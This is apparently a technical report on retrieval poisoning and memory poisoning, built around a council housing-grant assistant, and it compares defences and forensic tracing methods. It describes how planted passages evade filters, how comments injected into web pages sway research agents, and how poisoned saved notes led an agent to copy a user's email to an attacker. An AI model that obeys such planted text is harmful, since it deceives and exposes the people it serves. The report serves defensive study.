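Many published tests made planted texts too easy to filter out. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text, and genuine documents rarely contain it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used planted texts of this kind. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the filter removed genuine passages.

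Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's original texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. TrustRAG's own code did better. Given five passages at a time, its first stage removed 99% of the planted texts that contained the question and 85% of those that didn't, along with 8–10% of the genuine passages. But on medical questions, padding the planted texts to a normal length with shuffled words made that stage miss 83% of them, up from zero.

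Filters that look for outliers also tend to fail when planted passages fill the results. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores. With one planted passage per question, two detectors each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five planted passages, enough to fill every retrieved slot, neither detector caught any of the 96 successful attacks. Presumably five planted passages score about as evenly as five genuine ones.

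### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG as the first question-time defence with a mathematical guarantee. The model answers the question separately from each passage (or small group of passages), and a program combines the answers without trying to identify the poisoned passages. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer drawn from it or its group.

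Suppose the program simply counts answers. Let $a$ be the number of genuine passages that lead to the correct answer, $b$ the number that lead to the most common wrong answer, and $m$ the number of passages the attacker controls. At worst, all $m$ support that same wrong answer, which then has $b + m$ votes. The correct answer is certain to win if

$$a - b > m.$$

If ten passages are retrieved and every genuine one gives the correct limit, then $a = 10 - m$ and $b = 0$. The condition becomes $10 - m > m$, so the correct limit wins the vote with up to four poisoned passages and ties with five.

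In practice, some of the ten passages will not mention the income limit, and an answer of "I don't know" does not count as a vote. Altering a passage that gives the correct limit replaces a correct vote with a wrong one. If $c$ passages originally give the correct limit and none gives a wrong one, altering $m$ of them leaves $c - m$ correct votes and $m$ wrong ones, so the correct answer wins only if $m < c/2$.

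| Passages out of ten that give the correct limit | Planted passages the vote withstands | Altered passages the vote withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

(For planted passages, the table assumes that the correct ones rank highest, so the planted ones push out passages without a vote first.)

The council's store is probably near the bottom of the table, because the grant rules and the guidance note may be the only documents that give the limit. Altering one passage would tie the vote, and altering both would make it unanimous for 35,000.

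Counting whole answers works for multiple-choice questions, but "30,000" and "the limit is 30,000 a year" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts each keyword at most once per answer, keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from these alone. If the threshold is three, two planted passages can't get "35,000" included. The method lowers the threshold when few passages have an answer, so that it doesn't discard the correct figure.

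On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, in tests that mostly allowed one malicious passage out of ten. RobustRAG reduced the measured success rate of both PoisonedRAG and injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%.

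*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a different way to combine the separate answers. The method tests every pair of answers for contradiction and keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict, preferring those that rank higher in the search. This still favours whichever side has more passages.

### Geometric consensus

Making a model call for every passage is slow. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, published in August, look for agreement among the passages before calling the model:

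1. A separate encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, processes the question alone and then the question with each passage. The difference shows how that passage shifts the encoder's internal state.
2. The program limits unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. This leaves a list of numbers $z_i$ for each passage.
3. It finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages:

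$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert.$$

4. It scores each passage by how far its direction differs from that of $c$ and of its nearest neighbours. It discards the outliers and gives the model at most half of the retrieved passages.

A few extreme points can shift an average a lot, but they shift a geometric median much less as long as they are a minority. Quan and colleagues prove that the model receives no poisoned passages if poison makes up less than half of the retrieved set, the genuine passages cluster together, and every poisoned passage is far enough from every genuine one.

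The last condition is the weak point, because an operator can't check it without knowing which passages are poisoned, and the researchers don't claim that it holds for every false document. A copy of the grant rules with one changed digit could easily fail to meet it, because such a small change barely moves an embedding.

When one text in ten was planted, RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32–61% to 3–11% across three question sets and three small models. It also did well with two planted texts. The theorem allows up to four, but at about four the model began giving the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. The separation condition therefore seems to fail before the majority condition does.

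Attackers who knew how RAGSentinel worked but had no access to its encoder did only slightly better, for example raising their success rate from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. RAGSentinel's default encoder is a public model, so an attacker who guessed which encoder the operator used could test attacks on it beforehand.

### Layered checks and an attacker who adapts

*TriShieldRAG* tests whether one check catches poison that another misses, and reports the ways in which this approach failed. Its system has three stages, called rings. Ring 1 screens each passage for signs of poisoning, such as a copy of the question or stock phrases. Ring 2 ranks the remaining passages by source, agreement with the others and relevance. In Ring 3, three models from different companies answer from the same passages, and the system accepts an answer if at least two agree. If no two agree, it drops the least trusted third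 of the passages, retrieves again and takes a second vote.

TriShieldRAG reduced attack success from 79% to 1% on 100 Natural Questions questions, with five planted texts and five retrieved passages per question. Nearly all of the drop came from Ring 1 detecting the question copied into the planted texts. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the question and gave the texts ordinary titles, all 500 passed Ring 1. The attack then succeeded for 62% of questions with TriShieldRAG and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, it succeeded for 85% with TriShieldRAG and 86% without it.

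The defence made things worse on Natural Questions because Ring 2 measures agreement by shared words, and texts written to support the same false claim have many words in common. Planted texts began to outscore genuine ones once they made up 21% of the retrieved set, far below the 50% the researchers had expected. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. When the three models disagreed, the system sometimes discarded a genuine passage as the least trustworthy.

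Using models from three companies didn't help much, because all three read the same passages. The models agreed most, scoring 0.96 out of 1, when all five passages were poisoned and 99% of the answers were wrong. RobustRAG's votes are more independent, even with a single model, because each vote is based on different evidence.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, September 2026) also uses three layers. One groups the passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. Another removes passages whose opening words repeat the question. An optional third has a model answer the question without any passages, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

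With 50 passages retrieved and five planted, the first two layers cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of repeating it, the success rate on Natural Questions was 32% with the first two layers and 15% with the third added.

That third layer depends on what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about later events, and it returned no judgement on any of them. It would probably return none on the council's current income limit either. TrustRAG's second stage also relies on what the model learned in training, which it compares with the retrieved passages. This may explain why TrustRAG still reduced attack success in Dahal and Xiong's tests when poisoned passages filled the results.

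Another approach keeps retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), one agent turns passages into separate claims and another compares them, so the answering model receives only the claims that pass. According to Mohanty and colleagues, this takes three or four model calls per question. It should work well against hidden instructions, but a false statement such as "the limit is 35,000" is already a claim and would pass if nothing contradicted it.

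### Assumptions and costs

| Defence | What has to be true | Extra work per question | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Passages with the correct answer outnumber malicious ones | One model call per passage or group, and usually one more to combine the answers | Up to 21 percentage points, with small gains in some tests |
| RAGSentinel | Poison is a minority and lies far from genuine passages | 11 runs of a small encoder for ten passages | 0–15 points |
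| TriShieldRAG | Planted texts have a recognisable pattern, or are a small enough minority | Up to six model calls instead of one | Not reported, but it discarded a genuine passage for 11 of 100 questions with no attack |
| TRIS | Planted texts fall outside the largest group, repeat the question or contradict what the model knows | Little with two layers; 16–19 seconds with the third | 2–16 points, measured during an attack |

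Quan and colleagues obtained the accuracy figures for RobustRAG and RAGSentinel by running both on the same questions without an attack. RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, where a correct answer often needs facts from several documents. The housing-grant assistant could have the same problem if one passage gives the income limit and another explains whose income counts. On Natural Questions, an answer took 0.49 seconds without a defence, 0.99 seconds with RAGSentinel and 3.15 seconds with RobustRAG.

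These comparisons depend heavily on settings. In the *TRIS* tests, RobustRAG at first answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, it answered 67% correctly and attacks succeeded 3% of the time, though on only 30 questions. The researchers withdrew any claim that TRIS was better at stopping attacks. RobustRAG needed 31–36 model calls per question in that comparison, while TRIS with two layers needed one.

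A defence can also cause wrong answers. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same 100 HotpotQA questions with and without an adapted version of TrustRAG, using one planted passage per question. An automatic search for the attacker's answer suggested that TrustRAG had stopped 20 attacks from succeeding and caused 20 others to succeed. A manual check confirmed 16 of the preventions and six of the new failures. In most of the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it.

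Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%, as judged by another model.

Genuine changes are also a problem for any method that relies on the majority. Suppose the council raises the limit to 32,000 in its new rules, but three older guidance notes still give 30,000. A vote would favour the old limit, and a filter might discard the new rules as an outlier, because neither can detect that the council has replaced the notes. An editor knows this and can remove the notes from the next snapshot.

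### What each approach covers for the other

Question-time defences don't make a read-only store unnecessary for data that an organisation can control. Most of them work only when poisoned passages are a minority of what the retriever returns, and an open write path lets an attacker add enough to make them the majority. A resident with access to the "save this correction" tool could submit the false limit ten times in different words and fill all ten retrieved places. In a read-only snapshot, the number of poisoned passages can't grow between releases, and the council can check before each release how many passages support each important figure.

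The store has gaps that a question-time defence can partly fill:

| Situation | Reviewed, read-only store | Question-time defence |
|---|---|---|
| Residents save many false corrections | Prevents it | Fails once the false notes dominate the results |
| An approver accepts one false document that the official rules contradict | Leaves it in use until the next release | May remove or outvote it |
| An approver accepts a change to the only passage that gives the limit | Leaves it in use until the next release | Has no correct passage to prefer |
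| The assistant searches the live web | Cannot cover pages outside the store | May help if most retrieved pages are correct |
| A new rule conflicts with several old documents | Lets editors remove the old ones | May discard the new rule |

This division is based on how the methods work, because nobody seems to have tested a question-time defence and a reviewed, read-only store against the same attacker. The nearest comparison is He's thesis on building regulations, where a filter based on a manifest of official documents did much better than a check on the finished answer. RAG Security Bench is a much broader comparison of 13 attacks against seven defences. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. Xu and colleagues found no shared system for testing arbitrary defences against a standard set of attacks, and few tests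 in which the attacker knew the defence.

Quan and colleagues advise operators to treat RAGSentinel as one layer of defence, alongside monitoring and control over access to the store. A sensible order for the council would be to close the write paths first, then add a question-time check if it catches planted errors in the council's own documents without discarding too many correct passages.

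## What about data that has to change while the system runs?

The main objection to a read-only store is that much useful data is new, personal or written by the system itself. The grants office may close for a day because of a flood. A resident may want the assistant to remember which documents they have already sent, and an agent that works on a case for weeks needs its own notes. The store can't include any of this until somebody publishes a new snapshot.

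### How long a correction takes

Suppose the council publishes a snapshot every Monday and review takes two days. A correction that arrives at a random time spends two days in review and then waits for the next release. If $r$ is the review time and $T$ is the time between releases, the average delay is

$$r + \frac{T}{2} = 2 + \frac{7}{2} = 5.5 \text{ days}.$$

The shortest delay is two days and the longest is nine. Publishing daily would cut the average to 2.5 days without weakening the review, whereas halving the review time would save only one day. The council should therefore try publishing more often before shortening the review. Daily builds are practical because computing embeddings for the council's 2,048 passages would take about an hour at the speed measured earlier on a Raspberry Pi.

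Planned changes don't have to wait. If the council knows in February that the income limit will rise on 1 April, it can approve the new snapshot in March and switch the release pointer on that day. The delay mostly affects unplanned corrections, such as fixing a typing error.

### Stale answers and poisoned answers

Suppose 40 residents a day ask about the income limit, and the council makes four unplanned corrections to it a year. With an average delay of 5.5 days per correction, 880 residents a year get an out-of-date answer. A poisoned figure that goes unnoticed for 90 days gives 3,600 residents a wrong answer. If both kinds of wrong answer do equal harm, the delay is worth accepting when the read-only store prevents at least one such attack about every four years.

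These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how quickly the council notices a poisoned figure. If it caught every one within a day, each attack would mislead only 40 people, and the store would have to prevent 22 attacks a year to justify the delay.

Stale and poisoned data also differ in how much harm they can do. A stale income limit was once correct, and the assistant can print the snapshot's date beside it. An attacker can choose the most damaging false answer, such as a bank account for residents to pay into. But stale data can be more dangerous than poisoned data when it omits an urgent warning, such as a medicine recall.

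### An emergency release

For urgent corrections, the council can skip the wait for Monday and keep the second approver:

1. An editor proposes a change to one document. The repository rejects emergency proposals that touch more than one.
2. A second officer, on call that day, checks the change with whoever made the decision, using a phone number the council already had. Attackers often invent emergencies, so the officer shouldn't use contact details from the request.
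3. The usual programs build, sign and verify a new snapshot, and the release manager switches the pointer.
4. Another officer reads the change again on the next working day.

If no second officer is available, one person could be allowed to block a topic. The assistant would then give residents the office's phone number instead of an answer. Someone who stole that person's login could block any topic, but couldn't make the assistant give a false figure. The block should cover the whole topic, because hiding only the official passage might leave a wrong one as the best match.

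MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) acknowledges that extra approvals take time and recommends matching them to the consequences of a mistake. The advice is about AI agents' actions, but it also suits publication. One approver might be enough to publish a notice that the office is closed today, but not to change the income limit.

### Live web pages

An operator can't review the live web before an agent searches it. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured what an attacker could do with a comment on one popular page. They reused the 176 questions on 11 topics and the three open agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) from their count of sources. For each agent and topic, they found the user-generated page that the agent retrieved most often and wrote a recommendation of about 13 words for a product, service or business that doesn't exist.

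They posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results and added the words to the short extract from the chosen page, but only when the search had returned that page anyway.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| The report named the fake recommendation | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| The report named it, counting only runs that received the altered page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

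The paper's abstract gives the range 38–51%, which matches the last row. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22–37% of the time. Altering three pages per topic raised this to 33–46%.

The agents usually saw only short extracts because Reddit blocks simple downloads. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents full threads and added about 130 words to the end of three of them. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of reports included the fake recommendation.

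The attack's success varied by topic. When the search returned the altered page, 45–100% of reports on alternatives to a roadside assistance service named the fake alternative, compared with 0–30% of reports on cryptocurrency investments.

A real attacker might be less successful than these figures suggest. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would have to approximate with ordinary searches. They didn't test whether moderators would delete the comment before a search engine copied the page. The model writing the reports was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. On the other hand, the researchers put the planted text at the end of each page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

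They also didn't attack commercial agents, since that would have meant publishing false content. Of the two they examined, Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-generated pages, while OpenAI's equivalent took only three of its 748 from such pages.

After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying this on their forum. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements, and Co-STORM recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

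Filtering by perplexity would have made things worse, because the planted text read more naturally than genuine comments. Blocking eight user-generated sites lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues caution that the score hardly reflects the loss of first-hand experience. That loss matters to someone choosing a restaurant, but people don't need first-hand accounts to check a grant rule, so the housing-grant assistant could search only a short list of official sites. It should also keep a dated copy of every page it uses, so that staff can later see the text the model received.

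### A saved note as a write path

A planted passage in a searchable store has to outrank other passages before it can affect an answer. A saved note may not face this hurdle. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, keeps its memory in text files and loads them at the start of every session. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, write the model's starting input as

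$$C_0 = W \,\|\, u,$$

where $W$ is the saved memory, $u$ is the user's instruction and $\|$ means joining them. Anything an attacker gets into $W$ is therefore in the input every time.

Ma and colleagues tested how far a note alone changes an agent's behaviour by saving one with an instruction to include a short risk review in every document. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had requested it. It never added the review when the note was absent or when the user's instruction overrode the note.

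They then tested attacks in which the agent wrote the harmful note itself. In one, the agent reads an email containing a supposed standing rule to copy an extra address on outgoing messages, and saves the rule. In a later session, it copies the user's email to the attacker while completing the task correctly, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Across four kinds of attack and four models, 372 of 480 attempts (78%) succeeded.

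### Evidence of memory poisoning in use

Companies have already tried to poison assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies, in links emailed over 60 days. A typical link sits behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate these buttons, and their makers market the tools as a way to get cited by AI.

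Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. It found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer worked. This may be why MITRE still graded memory attacks "Demonstrated" five months later. Microsoft's count is still the clearest evidence that people outside research are trying to write to stored reference data for their own benefit.

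Researchers have shown more harmful uses. In the attack on ChatGPT that MITRE records as case CS0066, the planted memories contained instructions for the assistant to save sensitive information from future conversations and, in later sessions, to fetch a particular email from the attacker and obey it.

### MITRE's controls for agent memory

The first control in MITRE's advice on agent memory, Memory Hardening (M0031), is scoped access, which means checking that each read or write belongs to the right user, organisation, agent and session. This would fix the worst fault in the "save this correction" tool, which is that one resident's note reaches everyone. In its June guidance on AI memory, Microsoft (2026) recommends enforcing such limits outside the model.

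Scoped access doesn't protect a resident who pastes in a scam email, because the assistant may save the email's false claims to the memory it keeps for that resident.

The second control is to record the provenance of every update. Sources can get lost when an agent summarises a stranger's email and saves the summary, because the note then appears to come from the agent. *Summarize with AI* links cause a similar problem, since the request arrives as the user's own message. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes capping trust at the source's level:

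$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{trust in source}, \text{trust in content}).$$

The cap still applies when the information is summarized, much as Biba's rules lower a program's integrity level after it reads untrusted data. Without the cap, an attacker could get a high score just by writing confidently.

It also helps to save "an email claims the limit is 35,000" instead of "the limit is 35,000". *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory that stores other people's statements as claims, and the system never asserted one as fact in 42 trials. The test was small, with only 14 different questions.

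MITRE also recommends keeping known good versions and quarantining suspicious notes. But a poisoned note may do nothing for weeks, so the most recent version that seemed to work may already contain one. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks, some of which looked normal at each step and had visible effects only in later interactions. A note giving the limit as 35,000 isn't obviously suspicious, so it would be safer to quarantine every new note that could affect other people.

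The remaining controls limit the memory's size and how often it changes, set rules for deletion, and log reads and writes. A flood of notes would trigger an alarm, but a single false note probably wouldn't. Alarms based on an agent's behaviour can be too sensitive. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a rule that flags an agent when it consults its memory and then sends a message. With models that routinely check their memory before acting, the rule flagged 25–58% of harmless runs.

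MITRE notes that content filters don't replace these controls. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning.

### Personal data and the duty to erase it

Permanent versions can conflict with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If a resident's income is in snapshot 42, removing it from snapshot 43 leaves the old copy intact. Memory Hardening recommends both a deletion policy and a history of earlier versions, which can conflict in the same way.

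Deleting a record from a live index may not erase it. Many vector databases mark an embedding as deleted and stop returning it, but leave it in storage. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that someone with access to the storage can recover such embeddings. It also argues that the law requires erasure from every layer, including backups, but this is the paper's own interpretation, so an operator would need legal advice.

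One solution is to encrypt each resident's data with a separate key and keep the keys outside the snapshots. When a resident asks for erasure, the council deletes that resident's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old snapshots and backups. The encrypted files don't change, so their content hashes still match the signed manifest.

Deleting the key does not affect copies that were never encrypted. The assistant may have left the resident's details in logs, cached answers or embeddings, and an embedding can reveal much of the original text. The council also has to delete any backup of the key. The manifest should contain hashes of the encrypted files, because anyone could guess a short plain text, such as an income, and check the guess against its hash.

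Even completely deleting a record can leave a trace in the index. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) found that removing a record measurably changed which other passages the system retrieved, and that five well-chosen questions were enough to detect this. Some change is unavoidable because another passage takes the deleted one's place, but the index also kept old links between neighbouring records. Rebuilding the index from the remaining text should at least remove those links.

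The simplest answer is to keep personal data out of snapshots. The grant rules contain none, and the council can store residents' details in an ordinary database that supports deletion. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it.

### Mixed designs

Most applications that need changeable data can keep a read-only core and put everything else in a separate, labelled layer. *ZoneClaw* is the best-tested version of this idea for agent memory. It divides the memory into a fixed policy written by the user, a trusted zone, and an untrusted zone for claims from outside. Four copies of the agent have different permissions:

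- The planner breaks the user's request into tasks, and cannot see the untrusted zone.
- The observer reads emails and web pages and saves claims to the untrusted zone, but takes no outside actions.
- The gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and the trusted zone, and decides which to promote.
- The executor carries out the tasks without seeing the untrusted zone.

This cut successful attacks from 372 to 6 in 480 trials, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 119 of 120 harmful claims remained in the untrusted zone, but none reached the trusted one. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted three harmless facts in all 30 trials, so it wasn't refusing everything.

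The separation depends on the gatekeeper. When Ma and colleagues removed it and copied every claim into the trusted zone, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded, compared with none for the full system. Attackers who knew the design also failed against the full system in 30 trials, in which they planted fake approvals or split their instruction into harmless-looking pieces.

The gatekeeper is still a model, and it has little to compare a claim with when trusted memory doesn't cover the subject. The prototype also separates the four roles through instructions and tool permissions, without operating-system access controls. A read-only core gives a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

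Two other designs reduce what an attacker can reach. In one, the system saves proposed changes to a queue, and the assistant can't use them until someone approves them. *vouch* works roughly like this and records which agent made each proposal, which helps an operator reject everything from a compromised agent. But the agent's name comes from a configuration setting, so the record doesn't prove who made the proposal. In the other design, the system keeps each user's notes separate.

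| Design | What can change at runtime | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only core with a labelled layer | Notes and notices in the layer | Plant a false claim on a subject the core doesn't cover, or persuade the model to prefer the layer |
| Proposals that wait for approval | A queue that the assistant doesn't answer from | Get a false proposal past an approver, or flood the queue so that real corrections wait |
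| Notes kept apart by user | Each resident's own notes | Poison the notes of a resident who pastes in the attacker's text or clicks a link |

The council could combine all three. Residents would have private notes, anything meant for everyone would go into the queue, and the grant rules would stay in the core.

### Which source should prevail

When the layers disagree, the newest text shouldn't automatically win, because attacks such as CorruptRAG work by presenting a false claim as the latest information. It is safer to decide in advance which source has authority over each subject:

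| Question | Source that should prevail |
|---|---|
| What is the income limit? | The core |
| Is the office open today? | An approved notice until its expiry date, then the core |
| Which documents have I sent? | The council's case records, then the resident's own notes |
| What does another organisation's website currently say? | The live page, with its address and the date in the answer |

A program should apply these rules before the model receives any text. If the model receives both 30,000 from the core and 35,000 from a saved note, it may use the wrong one even if the note is labelled. For important figures, the program can look up the value in a table in the core and leave out notes on the same subject.

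A note that contradicts the core may still be right. If several residents insist that the limit is now 32,000, the council may have forgotten to publish the change. The assistant should keep answering from the core and send the disagreement to the review queue.

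## How is a poisoned store found and restored?

Suppose a false income limit of 35,000 gets past the approver and into snapshot 42 of the housing-grant assistant's data. The council publishes a snapshot every week, and the assistant gives the wrong limit for 22 weeks before anyone notices. The error is found at snapshot 64, when an officer rejects an application from a household earning 33,000 and the applicant shows the officer the assistant's answer.

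If programs updated a single live index in place, the council could correct the figure, but it might never learn when the figure changed, what else changed with it or which residents saw it. With old snapshots and good logs it can find out. A sensible order of work is:

1. Block the topic, and stop the automatic deletion of logs and old snapshots.
2. Identify the passages behind the wrong answer.
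3. Find the snapshot and the change that introduced them.
4. Close the route that the false text came through, and withdraw the affected snapshots.
5. Publish a corrected snapshot, and replace everything derived from the old ones.
6. Work out who received wrong answers.

Preserving the logs comes first because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence that the other steps need.

### What the logs have to contain

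Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, describe a tracing system that works from a record of the original answer. It logs the retrieved passages with their identifiers, the full text of the model's input, the position of each passage in that input, and the answer. This takes no extra model calls. The council would also need to log the versions of everything involved:

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
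| Time, question and answer | To find the residents affected |
| Snapshot number | To recover the exact text and index |
| Identifiers of the passages the model received, in order | To rebuild the model's input |
| Versions of the model, embedding program and system prompt | A change in any of them can change the answer |
| Settings that control the model's random choice of words | To make a repeat run as close as possible |
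| Saved notes and live web pages, in full | The snapshot has no copy of them |

Snapshots keep these logs small. Passage 812 of snapshot 42 will always have the same text, so the application can log just the two numbers. In a store that changes, the same identifier might later point to different text, so the application would have to log every passage in full.

If the supplier withdraws the model version that gave the answer, the council can no longer reproduce the answer, but it can still rebuild the input and check whether it contained 35,000.

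### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

The easiest method is to search the logged passages for "35,000". This fails if the wrong answer was just "yes, you can apply", or if the assistant refused to answer. Refusals may be a common symptom of poisoning. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5-mini refused to answer 88–97% of the targeted questions, although it might have refused some of them without an attack.

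Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, the first tracing system for RAG. It starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the top $k$ passages, and a model judges whether each one is written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true, so the model doesn't need the real income limit. RAGForensics removes the flagged passages and retrieves again, because other planted passages may move up to fill the gaps. It stops when the model has cleared $k$ passages.

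The researchers tested three attacks on three question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted texts per question. RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of the texts correctly. It still got at least 96% right when attackers who knew the design added the correct answer to their texts, or a sentence claiming that the text supported it. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran RAGForensics with three small open models as the judge. It detected PoisonedRAG on 85–99% of questions and took 5–17 seconds per question.

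RAGForensics does much worse on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, tested it on four such attacks. On two question sets, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the planted texts. After the researchers removed everything it flagged, the attacks still succeeded for 55–97% of questions across five question sets. They think instructions in the planted texts misled the judge.

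Their replacement, RAGOrigin, scores how responsible each text is for the wrong answer instead of asking a model to judge whether it is. It first decides how much of the store to examine. It ranks all the texts by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the first group of $k$, then the next, until half of the groups tried don't produce the wrong answer. For example, if the first group produces it and the second doesn't, RAGOrigin examines only those two groups.

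Each text $u$ in those groups then gets three scores:

- $\mathrm{ES}(u)$ is the similarity between the text's embedding and the question's.
- $\mathrm{SC}(u)$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text.
- $\mathrm{GC}(u)$ measures how likely the same small model finds the wrong answer, given the text and the question.

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them:

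$$\mathrm{RS}(u) = \frac{\mathrm{ES}(u) + \mathrm{SC}(u) + \mathrm{GC}(u)}{3}.$$

RAGOrigin uses a clustering program to split the texts into two groups by score, and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. In the main tests, which covered nine attacks and five question sets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed less than 1% of planted ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful GPUs.

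The clustering always produces two groups, so RAGOrigin will label something as poisoned even if nothing is. The researchers therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the fault is probably in the model. This check recognised 97% of errors that occurred without an attack. It can't distinguish an attack from an editor's typing error, though, because both put wrong text in the store. The record of who made the change is more useful for telling them apart.

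Both methods also assume that the user's report is honest. An attacker could report the correct limit, 30,000, as an error, and the program would trace it to the official rules and flag them for removal. *Who Taught the Lie?* acknowledges this risk and recommends a human check. The council already has one if it treats a flagged passage as a proposed deletion that a second officer must approve.

These accuracy figures may not carry over to one altered number in a genuine document, because the main tests used five texts per question that were written for the attack. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure relevance to the question, so genuine passages about the income limit would also score highly on them. Only the third score would distinguish a passage that gives the limit as 35,000 from one that gives it as 30,000.

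Chen and colleagues also built a detector, TRACE, that needs no report. It looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across the retrieved passages. It needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used with most commercial models. At a setting that detected 88% of attacks, TRACE raised false alarms on 13% of clean retrievals. The false alarm rate was 39% on 17 clean sets where at least three passages supported the correct answer. A well-kept store that repeats the income limit in several documents could therefore cause frequent false alarms.

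### Finding the false words inside a passage

The passage with the altered limit may also explain whose income counts, so deleting all of it would remove correct rules. Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, looks for the specific text behind the wrong answer. It hides one retrieved passage at a time and has the model answer again, to find the passage whose removal most weakens the wrong answer. It repeats this with sentences and then phrases, and finally cuts the selected phrase in half up to six times.

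The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1, giving higher scores for marking more of the planted claim and less of anything else. RAGCharacter's scores, averaged over six models, were 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, over 90% of the text marked by methods that flag whole passages was harmless.

RAGCharacter's advantage is partly due to the scoring. The scored span is normally the place where the wrong answer appears word for word, so a text search would do nearly as well on easy cases. For the council, comparing the flagged passage with its earlier version would probably be quicker than either method.

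### Searching through 64 snapshots

Once the council knows which line is wrong, it should be able to use the repository's history to find the change that introduced the error. Searching through versions is more useful when no line looks wrong, for example because someone tampered with an embedding or a graph link.

The council needs a repeatable test question, such as "What is the household income limit?", and a program that loads any snapshot and records the answer. Snapshot 64 is known to be bad, so the first bad snapshot could be any of the 64. Testing the middle one halves the possibilities:

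| Test | Snapshot | Answer | Where the first bad snapshot must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 30,000 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | 35,000 | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | 30,000 | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | 35,000 | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | 35,000 | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | 30,000 | 42 |

Six tests are enough for 64 snapshots because $2^6 = 64$, and a thousand snapshots would need only ten. Every test should use the same model and system prompt, so that only the data differs.

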